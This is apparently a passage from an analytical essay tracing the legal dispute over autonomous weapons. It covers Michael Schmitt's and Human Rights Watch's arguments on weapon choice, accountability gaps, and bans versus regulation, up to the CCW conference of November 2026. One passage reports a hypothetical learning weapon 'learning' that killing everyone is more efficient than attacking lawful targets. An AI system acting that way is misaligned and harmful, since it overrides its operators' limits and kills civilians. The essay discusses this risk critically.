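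Schmitt calls one precaution, the choice of weapon, the key to the controversy. An attacker must choose the weapon likely to do least harm to civilians, as long as this sacrifices no military advantage. If a crewed aircraft would kill fewer civilians than an autonomous weapon, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to the crew, the law would forbid using the autonomous weapon. In his Just Security post, Schmitt argued that a commander must likewise use an available autonomous weapon if it would reduce civilian harm.

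Schmitt suggested in 2013 that an autonomous weapon might harm civilians less than a crewed one, because it could have better sensors, carry non-lethal arms that crewed systems lack, or make better decisions in very dangerous places. He therefore thought a ban could lead to more deaths, since a commander without the autonomous weapon could lawfully use a more harmful crewed one if its expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

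The reasoning is sound, but the protection it offers depends on what counts as feasible. The term usually means "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including military ones. Schmitt admits this leaves "a fair degree of elasticity". Suppose planners expect two civilian deaths from the crewed aircraft and four from the autonomous weapon, with equal chances of success. If the crew is safe, the commander must send the aircraft. If the enemy has a one in twenty chance of shooting it down, the commander may call that risk significant and send the autonomous weapon. The two extra deaths are then lawful, provided four is not excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher say an attacker must accept more risk only where a reasonable attacker would, but that standard doesn't set a figure for the risk either.

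The duty to choose the less harmful weapon is weakest where armies most want autonomy. *Out of the Loop* explains why the United States would probably stop keeping a human in the loop. By some estimates a single Predator drone needs at least 55 people to operate it, enemies can jam its link to the operator, and humans may be too slow for future combat. An army could also use each of these reasons to argue that a human-controlled alternative is not feasible. An army that has replaced its crewed systems may have no alternative at all. The duty will therefore matter most when a commander has both autonomous and human-controlled weapons available and the enemy can neither threaten the crew nor cut the link.

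Human Rights Watch also had a precedent in cluster munitions, which armies used more widely than the weapons' defenders had promised. Before the 2008 treaty banning them, defenders often said that armies could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert. But even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas, although they already had a duty to take precautions.

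### Responsibility for unlawful deaths

Schmitt argues that people can be responsible for an attack even if no human controls it. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them. So is a commander who knew or should have known about the programming and did nothing, or who learned of the crimes later and failed to act against those responsible. If an operator sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix, the operator and anyone who gave the order commit the war crime of indiscriminate attack.

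Someone is clearly at fault in all of these cases, and Human Rights Watch had already accepted in 2012 that a commander could be liable for deploying such a weapon recklessly. The dispute is about an unlawful killing that nobody intended or foresaw. For example, a weapon might pass its tests and work well for weeks, then attack farmers for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

*Mind the Gap*, which the organisation again wrote with the Harvard clinic, examines this case in detail. A crime requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. The weapon has no state of mind, and its commander never ordered that attack. Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles:

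- The doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one.
- The commander must have known of the danger or received information alarming enough to require an inquiry. It is unclear whether one robot's mistake would count as a warning about every robot with the same software.
- Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to prevent the attack.
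- The commander must have had effective control, which a broken communications link could remove.

Most of these obstacles arise from treating the weapon as a soldier. If it is simply a weapon, a court can examine the conduct of the person who launched it without using a doctrine about subordinates. Human Rights Watch replies that this changes little, because the operator would probably not have foreseen the deaths. That is true, but someone who fires a missile that loses its guidance and hits a house would probably not have foreseen the deaths either, and has not committed a war crime.

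Human Rights Watch has a better argument about repetition. When a soldier murders civilians, prosecutors can charge the soldier even if the commander knew nothing. When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, there may be nobody to charge until the commander has received some warning, and the weapon could kill repeatedly before then. The comparison is uneven, since the soldier meant to kill civilians and the weapon's act is closer to an accident. But a software fault, unlike a soldier's honest mistake, can recur in every copy of a weapon.

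An attacker violates proportionality by launching an attack that a reasonable person would expect to cause excessive harm, but the war crime that states must prosecute under Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to know that the harm would be excessive. A commander who carelessly trusts an outdated limit could therefore break the rule without committing the crime.

Schmitt dismissed the idea of rogue robots in 2013 but later became more worried about unforeseen behaviour. In his 2015 post, he recalled asking an expert whether a very advanced learning system might "learn" that killing everyone was more efficient than attacking only lawful targets. The expert said this would certainly not happen in the immediately foreseeable future but could not absolutely rule it out as AI improved. Schmitt wrote that the answer "causes me great pause". None of the people he listed in 2013 as potentially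 responsible would clearly be guilty of such killings, unless a court decided that fielding such a weapon was reckless.

Human Rights Watch doubts that victims could win damages in court instead, even in the United States, where the courts are unusually open to claimants. The US government has kept its immunity from suits over policy decisions, combat and events in foreign countries. Contractors are usually immune too if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company did not hide known dangers. Even if a contractor had no immunity, a claimant would have to prove that the weapon was defective. A court could not infer a defect from civilian deaths alone, as it can from the failure of a car's brakes, because the law permits some incidental deaths and a weapon may cause them while working as designed.

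One of Human Rights Watch's examples weakens its case that autonomy creates the accountability problem. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the United States and the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. Both were immune because the case arose from combat, even though humans had made the decision to fire.

Schmitt pointed out in 2015 that a state is responsible under international law if its armed forces use autonomous weapons unlawfully. *Mind the Gap* agrees, and says that assigning responsibility to the state would be relatively easy. The two sides disagree about whether state responsibility is enough. Human Rights Watch still wants individuals punished, both for deterrence and for the victims' sake, and does not accept no-fault compensation as a substitute.

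The argument about deterrence is weak for deaths that nobody could have foreseen, because no individual had a warning to act on. A state that had to pay for every unlawful death would at least have a reason to test its weapons thoroughly. But making it pay is difficult, because the International Court of Justice held in Germany v. Italy (2012) that states are immune from civil suits even over serious violations of international law. A bereaved family would usually have to rely on its own government to press the claim.

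## Should they be banned or regulated, and how has the dispute developed since 2013?

States can ban a weapon that existing law allows, as many did with anti-personnel landmines, so Schmitt could not rebut the call for a treaty on legal grounds alone. He therefore ended his 2013 article with policy arguments. He argued that a ban would be premature, could harm civilians, and could deny soldiers a weapon that keeps them out of danger. He also expected the push for a ban to fail, because states seldom ban a weapon before anyone has used it.

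Schmitt's point about soldiers answers critics who objected to armed drones because the attacker ran no risk. He says that IHL does not oblige attackers to run risks, and that until 1949 it protected combatants almost exclusively. He limits the argument to cases where the weapon does not put civilians in more danger. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic (IHRC) replied to this and eleven other claims in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014). They wrote that remotely piloted drones already protect soldiers and leave the decision to fire with a human. That is true while the radio link works, but armies want autonomy partly because enemies can jam it.

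Schmitt's argument about civilians is a case for waiting, since he admitted the benefit was unproven. Waiting makes sense only if states could still refuse the weapons later, and Human Rights Watch and the clinic doubted they could. Their memorandum to diplomats, *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), warned that it would be hard to put the genie back in the bottle. In his 2015 Just Security article, Schmitt used the same image and conceded that states could wait too long.

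### The Harpy

In 2013 Schmitt wrote that no autonomous weapons had gone beyond the design stage. Two years later, on Just Security, he named Israel's Harpy as an example of a weapon with no human in the loop. The Harpy is a drone that searches an area for an enemy radar and dives into it. Israel sold it to China in the 1990s, so a weapon that was autonomous even in Schmitt's narrow sense existed well before 2013.

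Human Rights Watch and IHRC were still making the same mistake as Schmitt in May 2014, when they wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", although they defined them as weapons that select and fire on targets without meaningful human involvement. Both sides could avoid this problem by limiting the term to machines that hunt people, but neither side's definition includes that limit.

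The Harpy weakens the claim that a ban was premature, since states had a real example to study. The claim still has some force, because years of experience with a weapon that finds radars by their signals would teach states little about how a machine would behave in a street, where a guerrilla in a crowd emits no such signal. People may also be near a radar, and Schmitt suggested in 2015 that sensors could detect them and stop the attack.

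### What a treaty would add

In their 2014 rebuttals, Human Rights Watch and the clinic first addressed the claim that existing law is adequate. They argued that a treaty would make states' duties explicit and reduce the need to judge each weapon separately. It would also make the weapons plainly illegal for countries that never conduct weapons reviews. Above all, it could prohibit development and production, whereas IHL mostly governs use.

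They wanted a ban to cover development because they feared an arms race. As evidence, the 2013 memorandum cited *Out of the Loop*, an article by Schmitt and Thurnher, who opposed a ban. *Out of the Loop* had cited Pentagon studies that recommended "aggressively" building autonomy into future systems and suggested that autonomous weapons might become normal within a generation. The memorandum does not cite Schmitt's earlier reply, but the 2014 paper cites both the article and the reply. It quotes the reply on sensors, doubt, proportionality, battlefields without civilians and the choice of weapon, usually attributing the words to "one critic" and naming Schmitt in the notes.

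Schmitt had argued that the law already forbids using an autonomous weapon when a feasible alternative would do less harm. Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied that this rule protects civilians only from armies that obey it. Armies can disobey a ban too, but a state that has honoured a ban on production has no autonomous weapons in its arsenal when a war goes badly, unlike a state that has only promised to use them carefully.

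A treaty could also narrow the accountability gap. If using the weapon were always illegal, prosecutors could charge a commander for launching it without proving that the commander foresaw a particular massacre. This would deal with unforeseen deaths better than anything in existing criminal law, but only where states had written the offence into their own law.

The ban on development would be harder to apply. The two organisations would prohibit research only if the technology could be used solely in fully autonomous weapons, or if its developers explicitly intended it for such weapons. Software that recognises tanks is also useful in a drone with a human operator, so engineers could develop most of an autonomous weapon without breaking this rule. The last step might be a change to the software, which inspectors would struggle to detect.

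### Acting before the facts are in

Schmitt treated uncertainty as a reason to wait, but Human Rights Watch and the clinic borrowed the precautionary principle from environmental law to argue that it was a reason to act. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In their 2013 memorandum, the two groups applied this principle to weapons, arguing that the threat to civilians is serious, the science is uncertain, and a treaty would be cost-effective given the harm it might prevent.

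The memorandum's calculation includes the expense of negotiating and enforcing a treaty but omits the harm Schmitt had in mind, that civilians might die because a commander had to use a cruder weapon. If that risk is real, banning the weapons and allowing them could both cause irreversible harm, and the principle gives no basis for choosing between them.

Their point about trial and error is stronger. Developers improve complex software by finding out where it fails, and some failures appear only in situations that nobody thought to test. For a weapon, those situations may arise in a war with civilians present. Schmitt proposes waiting until the technology matures, but he doesn't say who would bear the risk in the meantime.

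Schmitt and Thurnher had predicted combat too fast for human operators, which would give autonomous weapons an advantage. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also warned that if machines on both sides responded to each other at that speed, a conflict could spiral out of control before anyone could intervene. A weapon could contribute to this even if each of its attacks complied with IHL, because IHL regulates individual attacks and has no rule about how quickly a war may escalate.

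Better evidence about casualties would not settle the whole disagreement. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over human life. Human Rights Watch and the clinic agreed, and said this objection should outweigh any benefits. Someone who accepts that would support a ban even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians. Schmitt considered the number of civilians saved the most compelling reason not to ban them.

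### How far the laser precedent goes

Schmitt's opponents relied more than he did on the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, the one modern preemptive ban he acknowledged. According to the 2013 memorandum, states never agreed that the lasers violated the core principles of IHL, and shared revulsion seems to have been decisive. By 2015 Schmitt accepted revulsion as a reason for a ban, writing that such rationales "have merit".

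Human Rights Watch and the clinic cited a June 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans as evidence of similar revulsion. It found that 68% of respondents with a view opposed fully autonomous weapons, as did 73% of active-duty military personnel. The military figure is probably unreliable, because a representative sample of that size would normally include only a handful of serving troops.

The laser protocol is also a narrower precedent than the proposed treaty needs. It bans the use and transfer of lasers whose sole or partial purpose is to blind people permanently, but not their development or production. The memorandum's examples of bans on development cover biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, all of which states had already produced. None of these treaties banned the development of a weapon before it existed. States could still negotiate the first treaty to do so.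 The two organisations developed the comparison with the laser protocol further in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) and repeated their call for a preemptive ban in *Making the Case* (2016).

### Regulation instead

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also opposed a ban in 2013, but their emphasis differed from Schmitt's. They thought prohibitions on military technology were likely to fail and preferred that governments gradually develop shared expectations about acceptable conduct, whether or not these became binding. This would require states, including the United States, to overcome their habit of secrecy about new weapons. Human Rights Watch and IHRC found that unrealistic and doubted that non-binding standards would restrain anyone in a war. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), Anderson and Waxman still considered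 a categorical ban unjustified and preferred to judge each weapon under existing law.

Schmitt moved further in his response to a July 2015 letter in which Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and more than 1,000 researchers called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They feared that the weapons would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. Schmitt wrote on Just Security that he found the letter "viscerally appealing" and had little doubt that somebody would use autonomous weapons to commit war crimes, but he asked whether their benefits might still outweigh the harm. He gave the example of Iraq in 1991, where government helicopters slaughtered Kurds and Marsh Arabs, and argued that an autonomous aircraft could have policed the skies. The example is weak because crewed aircraft could enforce a no-fly zone and did so in Iraq.

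He also noticed that the letter left room for some autonomous weapons. A commander might keep meaningful control over a weapon that is easy to recall, has narrow limits on what it may attack, or learns only in ways its designers have restricted. Schmitt thought that if control was the aim, regulation might achieve it better than a ban. He suggested that states could forbid autonomous weapons in cities and other places where they would particularly endanger civilians, and restrict their sale and transfer. He worried that a learning system might learn the wrong lesson, but he still thought it too early for a definite conclusion about a ban and did not rule out supporting one later.

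Schmitt's model was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols regulate landmines and incendiary weapons without banning them completely. The history of landmines offers support to both sides. States tightened the CCW's mine rules in May 1996, but many of them found the result so inadequate that they adopted a complete ban in September 1997. The United States, Russia and China, which have some of the largest armed forces, never joined the ban, but all three accepted the weaker 1996 rules.

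Human Rights Watch and the clinic argued that a ban is easier to enforce than regulation. They said a rule against using a weapon in populated areas invites arguments about what counts as populated, and an army that owns the weapon may be tempted to ignore the rule. They also argued that a ban creates a stigma that may influence states outside the treaty. But they acknowledged in their 2013 memorandum that treaty drafters would have to decide what counts as human intervention, which is at least as hard to define as a populated area. As an example of stigma, they credited international criticism with giving Syria a reason to disarm after using chemical weapons, but an international inquiry later held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017.

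### Thirteen years in Geneva

The parties to the CCW discussed autonomous weapons at informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. According to the CCW's *Final report* (2025), the 2023 meeting of the parties extended the group's work and asked it to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

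By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had provisional wording. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This is close to the Pentagon definition Schmitt used in 2013. The experts accepted the wording on the understanding that no part had consensus until every part did. They adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and passed the matter to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November.

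During that conference the campaign coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is a broader category. Nor is the figure a count of states that want a total ban, because a binding instrument might regulate most autonomous weapons and prohibit only a few.

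The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes this weaker outcome to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel.

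Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The decision makes some progress, since the experts may now draft a whole instrument and not just its elements, but states postponed the question that divided them in November.

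Russia told the conference that existing IHL governs autonomous technology, which was Schmitt's position in 2013. A group of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a binding protocol, and most governments taking part said that the laws of war were not made for automated targeting. Schmitt's 2015 article shows that these views are compatible, since he still thought IHL applied in full but also proposed additional limits by treaty.

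### Banning some and regulating the rest

Many supporters of a treaty now want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed this in 2021. Its plan would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where civilians are absent. States would limit how long, how widely and how often these weapons operate, and a human would have to be able to intervene. JURIST reports that after the November conference the organisation repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

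The limits on time and area would address Schmitt's concern about outdated proportionality judgments. The ban on targeting people goes well beyond anything he proposed, because it would apply even to soldiers in an empty desert. Human Rights Watch now also favours combining prohibitions with regulations, so its position is closer to Schmitt's than it was in 2013.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2023 it launched a non-binding declaration on military AI, and the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons, which still does not ban any class of them outright.

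| Proposal | Anti-radar drone such as the Harpy | Weapon that selects people in a city | Binding on states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban, from Human Rights Watch and IHRC in 2013 | Forbidden, if the definition means what it says | Forbidden | Yes |
| Red Cross, 2021 | Allowed within strict limits, if predictable | Forbidden | Yes |
| Schmitt's suggestions on Just Security, 2015 | Allowed where it poses no particular danger to civilians | Forbidden, if states adopt the urban limit | Yes, where states agree a treaty |
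| United States | Allowed if lawful, with senior approval | Allowed if lawful, with senior approval | No |

In 2013, Schmitt predicted that no state was likely to consider a ban seriously until the weapons' military potential and human consequences were better understood. The prediction is hard to test because he set no date and did not say how much understanding would be enough. Taken at face value, though, he was wrong about "any State", because 26 states supported a preemptive ban by July 2018, when most of the weapons in dispute were still hypothetical.

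Schmitt's 2015 version of the prediction has proved more accurate. He doubted that "States that actually go to war" would accept a ban soon, and questioned whether "the States that matter" would sign one. The opposition of the United States, Russia and Israel in 2026 fits that prediction, but these governments also resisted committing to negotiate any binding rules, including the kind of regulation Schmitt had thought they might find more acceptable.

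Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW without the states that object, as happened with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This would avoid the veto, but some of the main developers of autonomous weapons would probably not join. The treaty's effect on those states would then depend on stigma, which is a weak restraint on a government that thinks its enemies are building the same weapons.
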